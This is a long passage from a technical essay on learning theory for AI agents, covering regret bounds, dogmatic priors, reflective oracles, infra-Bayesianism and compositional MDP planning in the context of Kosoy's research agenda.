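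Over ten million steps, the agent's regret is several million. We would like it to grow only like a polynomial in the description length and the travel time, multiplied by the square root of the number of steps, T. A typical formula of this kind, 20 · √(20 · T), gives about 280,000, and the gap widens exponentially as n grows. No amount of computation would help, because each failed attempt rules out only one password. A predictor that sees the password's bits one at a time would lose only about n bits.

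A good bound must therefore depend on more than how much there is to learn. *Entropic Regret I Deterministic MDPs*, also by Kosoy, derives a bound that depends on both the prior's entropy and a measure of the hypothesis class's dimension. It applies to deterministic environments without traps. A million equally likely passwords have an entropy of only about 20 bits, so the dimension would have to account for the difficulty of finding the right one.

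Another approach is to assume that random actions have a good chance of reaching every state. This rules out environments with passwords, but Kosoy considers it too restrictive. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* instead proposes to split the description of an environment into a structured part, which the agent can be expected to learn, and a part treated as random. We would then compare the agent with a policy designed with knowledge of how the terminal works but not of the password. This resembles comparing a predictor only with others that lack access to a generator's seed. The standard seems fair, but Kosoy only hopes that a corresponding regret bound holds.

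### Learning what is safe

Without resets, an agent could learn about traps from someone else. In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand control to an advisor. The advisor must avoid irreversible mistakes and have at least some chance of taking a near-optimal action. In the heaven-and-hell example, an advisor who knows the right button solves the problem by pressing it.

It is hard to find an advisor who is still reliable in the situations that the agent creates. A person may act sensibly in familiar surroundings but not know what is safe inside a half-built nuclear reactor. The agent can ask for an explanation before it builds anything new, but then it can move only as fast as the advisor can understand.

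A less demanding assumption is that the agent knows some safe actions at the start. By exploring these, it may gradually discover that other actions are safe too. For example, it might learn about a frozen lake by testing the ice near the shore. We would judge the agent against the best policy that uses only actions it could have discovered in this way. Kosoy points out that with a rich prior, the agent can establish only approximately that a new action is safe, because some hypothesis will usually predict a disaster.

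Checking for safety can also be computationally hard. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) calls a policy safe if an agent following it can return when recalled, with at least a chosen probability. It proves that deciding whether a belief allows any safe policy is NP-hard. In the proof, the belief includes one environment for each possible setting of a formula's variables, and the agent can return only if the setting satisfies the formula. The number of environments therefore grows exponentially with the number of variables, whereas the puzzle above has only short lists of environments.

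### Priors that stop an agent from exploring

A bad universal prior adds only a constant number of bits to a predictor's total loss, but it can make an agent act badly forever. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by constructing *dogmatic priors* for AIXI. The construction applies to any computable policy, such as "do nothing", with rewards scaled so that the average future reward lies between 0 and 1.

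1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ over all computable environments.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does nothing, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else.
3. Make a new prior that gives weight 1/2 to ν and 1/200 to ξ. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so the new prior is universal too.
4. While the agent does nothing, ν and ξ make identical predictions. The odds therefore stay at 100 to 1, and ν keeps a posterior probability of about 99%.
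5. Any other action earns 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected reward is at most 1/101.

As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, it will do nothing, even in a world where getting up would earn 1 at every step. It predicts what it sees very well, but it never gets any evidence against ν because it never tries the actions about which ν is wrong. A predictor that used this prior instead of ξ would lose at most log2(200) bits, or about 7.6.

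Leike and Hutter show that the same construction works for every computable policy, so some universal prior makes AIXI imitate that policy almost exactly. They also describe an *indifference prior* for an agent with a limited lifetime. It scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so that every policy has the same expected reward. They conclude that AIXI cannot have a counterpart to the invariance theorem, which limits how much the choice of universal machine matters for prediction.

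These priors are extreme, and the indifference prior has to be designed for a particular lifetime, but an ordinary prior can cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step, and an unopened door leads irreversibly either to a reward of 1 per step or to nothing, with equal probability. The Bayes-optimal policy never opens the door, so the agent never finds out what is behind it. That may well be the right decision, but the agent depends on its prior being accurate in a way that a predictor doesn't.

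Leike and Hutter mention two remedies, adding extra exploration and making the agent optimistic about what it hasn't tried. Both lead the agent to test a dogmatic belief, but in a world with real traps the agent will also test the beliefs about hell that are true.

### The priors that work

Agents can learn efficiently if the environment is an MDP with few states and no traps. A typical algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state and plans as if every rarely tried action led to high reward. The agent therefore tries these actions, and either gets the high reward or soon learns that its estimate was too high. With 100 states, 4 actions and 1,000 trials of each action in each state, the agent needs 400,000 trials, plus the steps it takes to reach the right states. This class of environments is large, since the prior can cover every possible table of transition probabilities,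 and it still has a strongly feasible algorithm.

*Linear MDPs* allow many more states. Each state-action pair has a list of d known features, and the probabilities of the next state depend linearly on them. We can picture each move as a blend of d basic moves whose effects are unknown. In a world with a billion states and 50 basic moves, an agent can apply what it learns in one state to all the others, so the amount of data it needs depends on the number of basic moves, not the number of states. *Kernel MDPs* replace the list of features with a measure of similarity between state-action pairs, which can represent infinitely many features.

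The exact assumption matters. Suppose only the values of the best policy are linear in the features, while the transitions may be arbitrary. In some problems of this kind, an agent needs little data to find a good policy, but under standard complexity assumptions no efficient algorithm can find one, even if the environment is deterministic.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three problems with the priors that work. They require an environment without traps, but the real world contains actions that often can't be undone, such as jumping off a cliff. They usually include no form of Occam's razor, and they are not rich enough for sophisticated models of the world.

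The complaint about traps has a partial answer, since many results for linear MDPs rely on resets instead. Occam's razor also seems a smaller problem, because one can often weight a list of hypotheses by simplicity. The lack of richness is much harder to fix. Even the earlier world of 100 on-off objects has far too many states for a table. A linear MDP can handle such a world only if someone has already found a short list of features that captures how it changes, and finding that list is a large part of learning about the world. Kosoy hopes to avoid this with languages that build large MDPs out of small parts.

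### When predicting is easy and exploring is not

*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) proves that combining a good predictor with a separate method for exploring can fail to produce a good agent, even when the prediction is easy. The paper studies *block MDPs*, in which the agent sees complicated observations, such as camera images, produced by a much smaller set of hidden states. Each observation belongs to only one hidden state, but the agent has to learn which.

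The proof relies on a problem called *learning parities with noise*. Someone chooses a secret set of positions in an n-bit string. The learner sees many random strings, each labelled with whether it has an even or odd number of ones at those positions, but a fixed share of the labels are wrong. If every label were correct, the learner could find the positions quickly by solving linear equations, but with the errors the best known methods take nearly exponential time. Cryptographers use the problem as a source of one-way functions.

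Assuming that this problem is hard, Golowich and colleagues construct a class of block MDPs in which exploring is computationally harder than the matching regression problem, a standard prediction task on labelled data. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can learn to earn high rewards in block MDPs in general, even with an oracle that solves the regression problem instantly. Unlike the earlier cryptographic argument, this result doesn't depend on prediction being infeasible.

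An algorithm can also explore with little data but need too much computation to choose its next experiment. *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (2018) shows this for OLIVE, a method that at each stage picks the most optimistic estimate of future rewards still consistent with the data. The paper proves that finding this estimate is NP-hard even in MDPs with few states, which other algorithms can solve efficiently, so the difficulty in these MDPs comes from the method.

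Planning is also harder when the agent sees the results of its actions late. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) reports that planning with a constant delay is NP-hard in general. The agent has to keep track of all the actions whose results it hasn't seen, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the delay. Efficient algorithms exist if the environment is deterministic or only mildly random, since the agent can then work out roughly where its recent actions have taken it.

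## What happens when the world is not among the hypotheses?

The regret bounds for agents assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. This is almost certainly false for an agent in the physical world, and making the prior tractable worsens the mismatch. To come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour, an agent typically needs a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that this usually requires hypotheses that take little compute to simulate. But the world contains the agent itself and other things that may be more complex than the agent. No agent can run a full, real-time simulation of a world that includes its own computer. If it could forecast its own next action, it could read the forecast and act differently, which would make the forecast wrong.

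More computing power does not remove the problem. AIXI considers every computable environment, but an environment that contains a second AIXI is not computable. Kosoy (2017) notes in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that a forecaster always takes more time than any hypothesis it uses. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) likewise write in *Embedded Agency* that one obstacle for an agent inside its environment is that its models must fit within the world they describe. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy said that a Bayesian agent has a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity, because all of its hypotheses do. The agent gives this belief probability 1, so no evidence can change it.

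### Learning from false hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only the hypotheses that heads has probability 1/4 and that it has probability 3/4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so the logarithm of the odds moves up or down by ln 3 at every toss and never settles. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. The odds are then 3^100 to one, or about 5 · 10^47, in favour of one of two false hypotheses. If the tosses continue, the odds will eventually reverse, and the reasoner will become just as certain of the other hypothesis.

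A reasoner who is certain of either hypothesis loses on average ½ · log2(4) + ½ · log2(4/3), or about 1.21 bits per toss, while a forecast of 1/2 loses 1 bit. Over 10,000 tosses, the difference is about 2,000 bits. A reasoner with equal prior weights starts with the correct forecast of 1/2 and gets worse by updating. Different weights would not help, because a mixture never gives the data a higher probability than its best hypothesis does.

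The mixture bound still holds here, so the reasoner loses at most 1 bit more than the better of the two hypotheses, but both are bad. Kosoy told Filan that Bayesian reasoning has no general guarantees when the prior is wrong in this way. That claim is right about convergence to the truth but too strong for total log loss.

If one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others, the posterior does settle on it. Suppose the class is finite and the observations are independent draws from a distribution μ. The average log loss of each hypothesis then approaches the loss of μ itself plus the relative entropy of μ from that hypothesis. The posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest relative entropy. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the hypothesis 3/4 loses about 1.05 bits per toss and the hypothesis 1/4 about 1.37. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds in favour of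 3/4 are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion to one.

The hypothesis with the lowest log loss may not be the most useful one, though. For example, a daily record might show whether high tide came before noon and whether each of ten fish prices rose. One hypothesis assigns probability 0.99 to the correct tide result each day, but also assigns probability 3/4 to each price rising. Another treats the tide and the prices as tosses of a fair coin. If the prices do behave like fair coins, the first hypothesis loses about 12.1 bits per day and the second loses 11. After a year, the odds against the first hypothesis, the only one that can predict the tides, are typically around 2^400 to one.

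Raising each likelihood to a small power would slow the updating. With a power of 0.01, the reasoner with the fair coin typically has odds of only 3 to 1 after 10,000 tosses, and the forecast then loses about 1.05 bits per toss instead of 1.21. But if the coin has a bias of 3/4, this reasoner needs about 1,260 tosses to reach odds of 1,000 to 1, while an ordinary Bayesian needs about 13. Slower updating would also only delay the rejection of the tide table, not prevent it.

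Convergence is harder to prove when observations depend on one another. The available results assume that the environment is *ergodic*, which Kosoy describes as settling into stable statistics. She objects that the interesting things in the real world happen before equilibrium.

For agents, one approach adds a term to the regret bound that grows with the distance between the true environment and the hypothesis class. If this term is 0.01 per step, it adds 10,000 to the regret over a million steps. Appel and Kosoy (2025) object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that such results typically require a model that is nearly right in every state, while realistic approximations often fail outside some range of conditions. Another approach makes no assumption about the environment and compares the agent with the best policy on a fixed list. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On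 the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that when the agent sees only the results of its own choices, the regret grows like the square root of the number of policies, so a list of 2^100 policies multiplies it by 2^50.

### Agents that predict each other

Two agents that try to learn about each other may not both be able to have realizable problems. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game many times, and each has a prior over the other's possible strategies. A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to the other player's actual strategy, and Bayesian forecasts then converge to what that player does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993.

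In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. A short argument shows that two deterministic learners cannot both have a grain of truth:

1. Suppose that each player's prior covers only deterministic strategies and gives positive weight to the strategy the other is really using.
2. By the mixture bound, each player makes only finitely many wrong predictions of the other's moves.
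3. Each player makes the move that would win if its prediction is right.
4. From some round on, both predictions are always right, so both players win every round, which is impossible.

Kosoy and Pathak point out that a strategy that does well against every strategy in some class may have to lie outside that class. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's may not be, and then at least one of them faces a nonrealizable problem. Meulemans and colleagues cite papers by John Nachbar from 1997 and 2005 on how hard it is to avoid this problem for any nontrivial class.

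The players in matching pennies could avoid this problem by tossing fair coins. Each would then forecast that the other plays heads with probability 1/2, so any move would be a best reply, including another coin toss. But the forecast alone gives them no reason to randomise with exactly these odds.

*Reflective oracles* supply the missing randomness. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0, which is a contradiction. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the program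 would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. But when the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and if it answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 half of the time, consistent with that probability.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, applies this to prediction. The hypotheses are all the random processes that programs with access to a fixed reflective oracle can generate. If a program sometimes fails to produce a next symbol, the oracle determines how to assign the missing probability. The class then contains a predictor that dominates every process in it, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses. No computable predictor can dominate all computable processes, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

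In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used reflective oracles to build agents whose hypotheses include environments with other agents of the same kind. The solution has two weaknesses. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, but, as with AIXI, that doesn't help an agent that must act by a deadline. There are also many reflective oracles, and all the agents have to use the same one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares this to having a central authority coordinate their designs. Kosoy and Pathak still regard it as an open problem to find a natural and general class that contains its own learner.

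Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. The agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent is certain that its copy will choose as it does, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed would defect, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other does. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is rational.

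A simplicity prior encourages the first kind. If a program for an agent takes 1,000 bits, adding a second copy of it to a universe takes only a few more bits, while adding an unrelated agent of the same size takes about 1,000 more. The prior therefore greatly favours universes whose inhabitants resemble one another.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents have a grain of truth, their play approaches what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are correlated with other agents' actions. These beliefs can be wrong about actions the agents never take, so such an equilibrium can still be bad. For agents with a universal prior, the proof that they have a grain of truth again relies on a reflective oracle.

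### Hypotheses that leave things open

Incomplete models weaken the requirement that the world be among the hypotheses. For example, suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. The incomplete model "even bits are 0" is the set of all probability distributions that give probability 1 to a 0 at every even position. This set is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of its members also belongs to it. The true process can be in the set even if the odd bits are uncomputable.

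Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, some forecaster learns every true model on the list. Several can be true at once, such as one about the even bits and another about every tenth bit. If the true process belongs to the set of processes a model allows, the forecasts approach that set with probability 1, even if the bits the model leaves arbitrary depend on the forecasts.

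The forecaster works like a betting market. It sets a price for every bet on the future, and a collection of imaginary gamblers trade at these prices. One gambler bets on the model that the even bits are 0. If the forecast gives the next even bit a probability of only 0.7 of being 0, this gambler pays 0.7 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the bit is 0, and earns 0.3 if the model is true. The forecaster chooses its prices so that the gamblers together cannot make a net profit, whatever happens. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. Each gambler can then make only a limited profit. If the forecasts kept violating a true model, that model's gambler would make unlimited profit, so the forecasts must approach the model.

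Incomplete models can also restrict probabilities without fixing them. In one of Kosoy's examples, a sensor with three possible readings gives a uniformly random one 30% of the time, so each reading has a probability of at least 0.1 at every step, whatever the sensor is measuring.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence for the forecasts, and Kosoy explicitly leaves aside how much computation they require. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives rates for a related problem. The learner may name several possible labels at each step, and its answer is correct if it includes the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis excludes. For every class of such hypotheses, the best guaranteed number of mistakes over N steps is constant, √N, or N, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million steps, that would be roughly a handful of mistakes, a thousand, or a million.

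### Can an ordinary mixture learn part of a sequence?

Incomplete models may not be necessary for prediction. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane studied sequences in which some bits follow a computable rule and the rest are arbitrary. According to Kusum, they showed that Solomonoff's M may fail to learn even a simple rule, such as that each bit in an even position repeats the bit before it. But the rescaled version of M learns every deterministic rule of this kind.

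Kusum obtains a stronger result for the predictor ξ that uses a reflective oracle. The idea is to compare ξ with a hypothesis that borrows ξ's own forecasts. For "even bits are 0", it works as follows:

1. Define a hypothesis ν that gives a 0 probability 1 at every even position and copies ξ's forecast at every odd position.
2. Because of the reflective oracle, ν is in the class, with some weight w. By dominance, ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x).
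3. Write each side as a product of forecasts for successive bits. The forecasts for the odd bits are the same on both sides, so they cancel.
4. What remains shows that ξ loses at most log2(1/w) bits on all the even positions together.

If w is 2^-20, a reasoner who bets on the more probable symbol makes at most 20 mistakes on the even bits, no matter how long the sequence is or what the odd bits are. The same comparison works for rules that hold only with some probability. If a rule gives computable upper and lower limits for the probability of the next bit, ξ's forecasts approach these limits with probability 1. Lattimore and colleagues had left the case of random bits open for Solomonoff's own prior.

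The second step is the obstacle for an agent with limited resources. Computing ν takes about as long as computing ξ, and a mixture normally takes longer to compute than any hypothesis in it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore lists an extension to priors with limited resources as an open problem, and suggests that a limit on memory may be easier to handle than a limit on time. Extending the result from prediction to action is also on its list of open problems.

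### Acting on the worst case

If a hypothesis leaves part of the world open, an agent cannot calculate the expected reward of its policy. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, instead uses the policy's lowest expected reward under any distribution the hypothesis allows. Suppose an agent watches 100 bits and may bet 1 unit on each of them or pass. If it knows only that the even bits are 0, betting on just those bits guarantees a gain of 50. Betting on 0 every time guarantees no gain, because the odd bits could all be 1. The policy with the best worst case is therefore to bet on the bits the hypothesis predicts and pass on the rest.

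An infra-Bayesian agent can still have a prior. It weights the incomplete models and averages over them, using the worst case only within each model. If the odd bits also turn out to follow a pattern, the agent can exploit it as long as some model in its class describes it. The class must therefore still contain a model that is both true and informative. The incomplete model "anything can happen" is true of every world, but it guarantees no gain.

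Updating takes more care than in ordinary Bayesian inference. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* with two environments whose probabilities are unknown. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads".

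When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in the first environment and makes no difference in the second. The table gives the expected reward, calculated before the toss, for each of the agent's two options when the coin lands heads.

| If the coin lands heads, say | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

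An agent that doesn't randomise should therefore plan to say "tails". But if it sees heads and then considers only the rewards still available, each option gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both look equally good and the agent has lost its reason to follow the plan. To avoid this, it has to remember how much it would have earned on average from the outcome that did not occur, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding these amounts back gives the values in the table. An infra-Bayesian belief therefore consists of distributions that each carry such a number, and the agent updates both the distributions and the numbers.

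An infra-Bayesian agent can also handle some environments that predict its behavior. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains a thousand dollars. The opaque box contains a million dollars if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent can use two environments, one for each prediction, with the fictional rule that it gets an unlimited reward if it proves the prediction wrong. The worst case is then always an environment with a correct prediction. Taking only the opaque box guarantees a million dollars and taking both guarantees only a thousand, so the agent chooses the first option. It doesn't need to simulate the predictor to do this.

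Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It stores only the corners of each set, since the worst case always occurs at a corner. They report that it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents in a test with unknown probabilities. The agent handles only problems whose state doesn't change, so the results are little evidence of how such an agent would act in a rich world.

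### How much regret is unavoidable?

In a *robust bandit* problem, the learner chooses an action in each of T rounds. The true hypothesis gives a set of possible distributions for the outcome, and an adversary picks any one of them. Let V be the highest expected reward that an action can guarantee under the true hypothesis. Regret is T · V minus the learner's expected total reward. It therefore compares the learner with somebody who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. If several hypotheses are true, a learner with low regret against each of them earns nearly the best of their guarantees.

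This standard is easier to meet than low regret relative to the best policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy mention a family of environments in which that regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced robust bandits under another name and proved the first regret bounds for them. For a broad class of linear problems, regret grows like √T, which matches the best possible rate in ordinary linear bandits. Appel and Kosoy then developed a general theory that also covers repeated episodes in an MDP whose transitions are only partly determined. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the regret is at most about H · √(S³ · A · T), ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and 100 million episodes, this is about 6 million, compared with about 74 million from an earlier bound.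 But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret.

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case of the linear problem. For example, the learner might choose a number x between −1 and 1 and then see a point (y, z) in a disc of radius 1. The true hypothesis fixes the average of y at x/2 and leaves z open, and the reward is y + z/10. If the learner chooses x = 1, the average of y is 0.5 and the adversary can push the average of z down to about −0.87, so the guaranteed reward is about 0.41 per round. The learner initially knows only that some linear equation connects x, y and z. Roughly, the algorithm works as follows:

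1. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of actions and average outcomes it has learned are possible.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest value of the reward plus a penalty for outcomes outside the ellipsoid. It then chooses the action for which this value is highest. The rule is optimistic, because outcomes the learner has not yet seen count for less.
3. It repeats the action and averages the outcomes. When the average has strayed far enough outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid and returns to step 2.

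The learner needs to enlarge the ellipsoid only about log T times, so its regret stays close to √T. It also never has to learn about outcomes the adversary doesn't use.

Small changes to the problem make it intractable. If the possible outcomes form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent instead of a ball, finding the best action is NP-hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. The same is true if the actions form a general shape with flat sides, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is computationally hard. The hardness results are discouraging because triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents are a natural way to represent the probabilities of several outcomes.

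Incomplete models make it much more plausible that some hypothesis is true, but they do not by themselves make a prior rich or tractable. The efficient algorithm covers problems with linear equations and no changing state. A more expressive class would need a language for describing incomplete models, and infra-Bayesian logic is one proposal.

### Uncertainty about computations

A world can have a short description that takes too long to run. For example, a program of a few thousand bits might reproduce the weather exactly but need a year to compute tomorrow's. An ordinary Bayesian has to leave this program out of a tractable prior. Another kind of agent could accept the hypothesis "the weather follows this program" and treat the program's output as not yet known. It could then learn about the output from faster computations, such as running the program on smaller regions.

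*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It uses a market, a construction that Kosoy's forecaster generalises. Traders buy and sell bets on statements such as "this program outputs 1", and the market sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. If the outputs of a family of programs follow a pattern that an efficient trader can spot, the prices eventually reflect it.

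*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four shortcomings of logical induction as a basis for an agent. Its guarantee covers beliefs, not success in achieving goals. It gives no useful bound on how long learning takes, and it learns from a fixed sequence of theorems instead of choosing which computations would be most informative. It was not designed to be computationally feasible. And it does not use what it learns to improve how it learns.

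Kosoy's proposed *metacognitive agents* are meant to fill these gaps. Besides acting in the world, such an agent can run any program and observe the output. It has beliefs about computations and updates them the same way it updates its beliefs about the world. The hypothesis that the world follows some program can then be true and have a short description, even if the agent could never run the program to the end. The agent could even hypothesize that the world was drawn from Solomonoff's prior, which is short to state, and be uncertain only about what the programs in that prior would output.

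This could also help with traps. Running a program seldom does irreversible harm, so an agent that survives long enough can experiment freely with computations. It may learn which plans tend to work and use this to plan better in a world where mistakes are permanent. It might also discover better learning methods and adopt them.

The proposal moves the problem from hypotheses about the world to hypotheses about computations, which still don't include the true one. No computable hypothesis is right about the output of every program, so the agent's beliefs about computations have to be incomplete models or something similar. The cryptographic limits on prediction also remain.

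Such an agent would therefore need a rich and tractable prior over computations. One starting point is research on how to identify an unknown finite automaton. A learner can do this efficiently if it can run the automaton on any input and gets a counterexample whenever it proposes a wrong hypothesis. In practice, the learner can find counterexamples by using its current hypothesis to answer questions until it makes a mistake. But the number of queries grows with the number of states, and an automaton with a short description can have astronomically many. Kosoy is looking for a method in which the number of queries grows with the length of the description instead.

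## Could the structure of the world make a rich prior cheap?

A hundred objects with 10 possible states each have 10^100 joint states, far too many for any agent to list. But the agent might describe the same world part by part. Suppose each object's next state depends only on its own present state and those of at most two others. For each action the agent can take, each object then needs a table with 1,000 rows, one for each combination of three present states, and 10 probabilities in each row. Together, the 100 tables contain a million numbers per action. Researchers call an MDP described this way *factored*.

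Learning such a description can take surprisingly little computation. The agent doesn't know which other objects affect a given one, but there are only 4,951 possibilities: none, one of the other 99, or one of 4,851 pairs. The hundred objects together therefore have about 10^369 possible wiring diagrams. If the agent sees every object at every step, and its prior treats the objects' tables and connections as independent, the sum over diagrams splits into 100 separate sums, much as the sum over context trees does. The agent then updates about half a million sets of counts per step. Not knowing the diagram adds at most about 1,230 bits to its total log loss, on top of the loss from not knowing the numbers in the tables. Forecasting one step ahead is therefore strongly feasible in this world, but planning is much harder.

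### Short descriptions of hard problems

A row of n cells, each updating according to its own state and those of its two neighbours, can imitate any computer with n cells of memory if the rules are suitable. Suppose an agent in this world must choose, before the computation starts, between a sure reward of 0.5 and a bet that gives a reward of 1 if the computation ends with "yes" and 0 otherwise. An agent that always chose correctly could solve every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, so planning in this world is PSPACE-hard. The earlier hardness results for agents relied on hidden information, but here the agent sees everything, nothing is random, and the rules are short.

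Computing a policy in advance may not help either. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* proves that some MDPs with short descriptions have optimal policies that take more than polynomial space to write down, unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. (The hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes built on NP, and most complexity theorists believe that it doesn't collapse.) Even with years to prepare, a planner could not write down an optimal policy of manageable length for these MDPs. No algorithm can quickly compute the best action from the description and the current state either, because such an algorithm would itself be a compact way to write the policy.

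A language for hypotheses therefore has to do more than keep descriptions short. *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2025) calls a representation compositional if it is expressive but can be described as a simple function of its parts. The row of cells seems to fit that idea very well, but planning in it is hopeless.

AIXI's language consists of all programs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* observes that capping their running time doesn't work well, perhaps because the cap is unrelated to how the language puts programs together. Kosoy instead wants a *frugal* language, whose ways of combining parts keep planning feasible. The agenda lists three starting points.

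### Planning with frequencies

The most developed candidate, *compositional polytope-MDPs*, builds large environments out of small MDPs. For example, one small MDP might describe a machine that is either working or broken. While the machine works, the agent can run it gently or hard. Running it gently earns 1 per step and breaks it with probability 0.1, while running it hard earns 2 per step and breaks it with probability 0.5. When the machine is broken, each step of repair earns nothing and succeeds with probability 0.5.

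We can plan by asking how often each thing happens in the long run. Let g, h and r be the shares of steps that the agent spends running the machine gently, running it hard and repairing it. Then

g + h + r = 1

0.1·g + 0.5·h = 0.5·r.

The second equation holds because, in the long run, the machine breaks as often as the agent repairs it. The solutions without negative shares form a line segment. At one end the agent always runs the machine gently, with g = 5/6 and r = 1/6, and at the other it always runs it hard, with h = r = 1/2. The average reward, g + 2h, is linear, so it reaches its maximum at an end. It is 5/6 for gentle running and 1 for hard running, so the agent should run the machine hard.

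The same method works for any small MDP. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains that the long-run shares of time a policy can spend on each state-action pair form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, because they obey one balance equation for each state. *Online Learning in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that every corner comes from a policy that doesn't randomise, so some such policy is optimal. Linear programming finds one in polynomial time.

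Kosoy's language has two operations for combining such parts. One places independent processes side by side. They take turns to move, and the total reward is a weighted sum of their rewards. For example, somebody planning next month's exercise and research can mostly plan them separately. The shares in one process don't constrain those in the other, so the planner only has to combine their lists of equations. For a hundred independent objects with 10 states each, it solves 100 small problems without enumerating the 10^100 joint states.

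The other operation puts fast processes inside a slow one. Someone planning a trip to Paris chooses a hotel, navigates a booking site and moves a finger to a key, but needn't think about the finger while choosing the hotel. In the language, the long-run shares of the fast process act as the agent's "action" in the slow one.

Suppose the machine serves a customer who reviews the contract once a month and leaves with a probability equal to the share of time the machine was broken. While there is no customer, the machine earns nothing, and a new customer arrives each month with probability 1/4. In the slow process, the agent's action is the share of time the machine is broken, which can be anything from 1/6 to 1/2.

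| How the agent runs the machine | Share of time broken | Reward per step with a customer | Share of months with a customer | Overall reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gently | 1/6 | 0.83 | 60% | 0.50 |
| Hard | 1/2 | 1.00 | 33% | 0.33 |

Gentle running is now better. The planner found this by solving one small problem for the machine and another for the customer. The second problem needed only the share of time the machine is broken and the reward that goes with that share. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that this operation formalises instrumental values. Here, the agent looks after the machine because doing so helps it keep the customer.

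A description can stack levels and use the same definition in several places. If each of the ten states at one level contains a copy of the same ten-state process, and this nesting continues through twelve levels, the environment has 10^12 states but its description has only twelve tables. According to the agenda, the optimal policy is computable in time polynomial in the length of the description, as Kosoy's third condition for a frugal universal prior requires.

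### What the two operations leave out

This guarantee assumes, among other things, that the fast process has time to settle before the slow one moves. If the agent runs the machine gently, the effect of starting with a broken machine is multiplied by 0.4 at each step, so over a month of 1,000 steps, starting with a broken machine changes the share of broken time by only about 0.001. But a customer who checked every two steps would mostly be reacting to luck.

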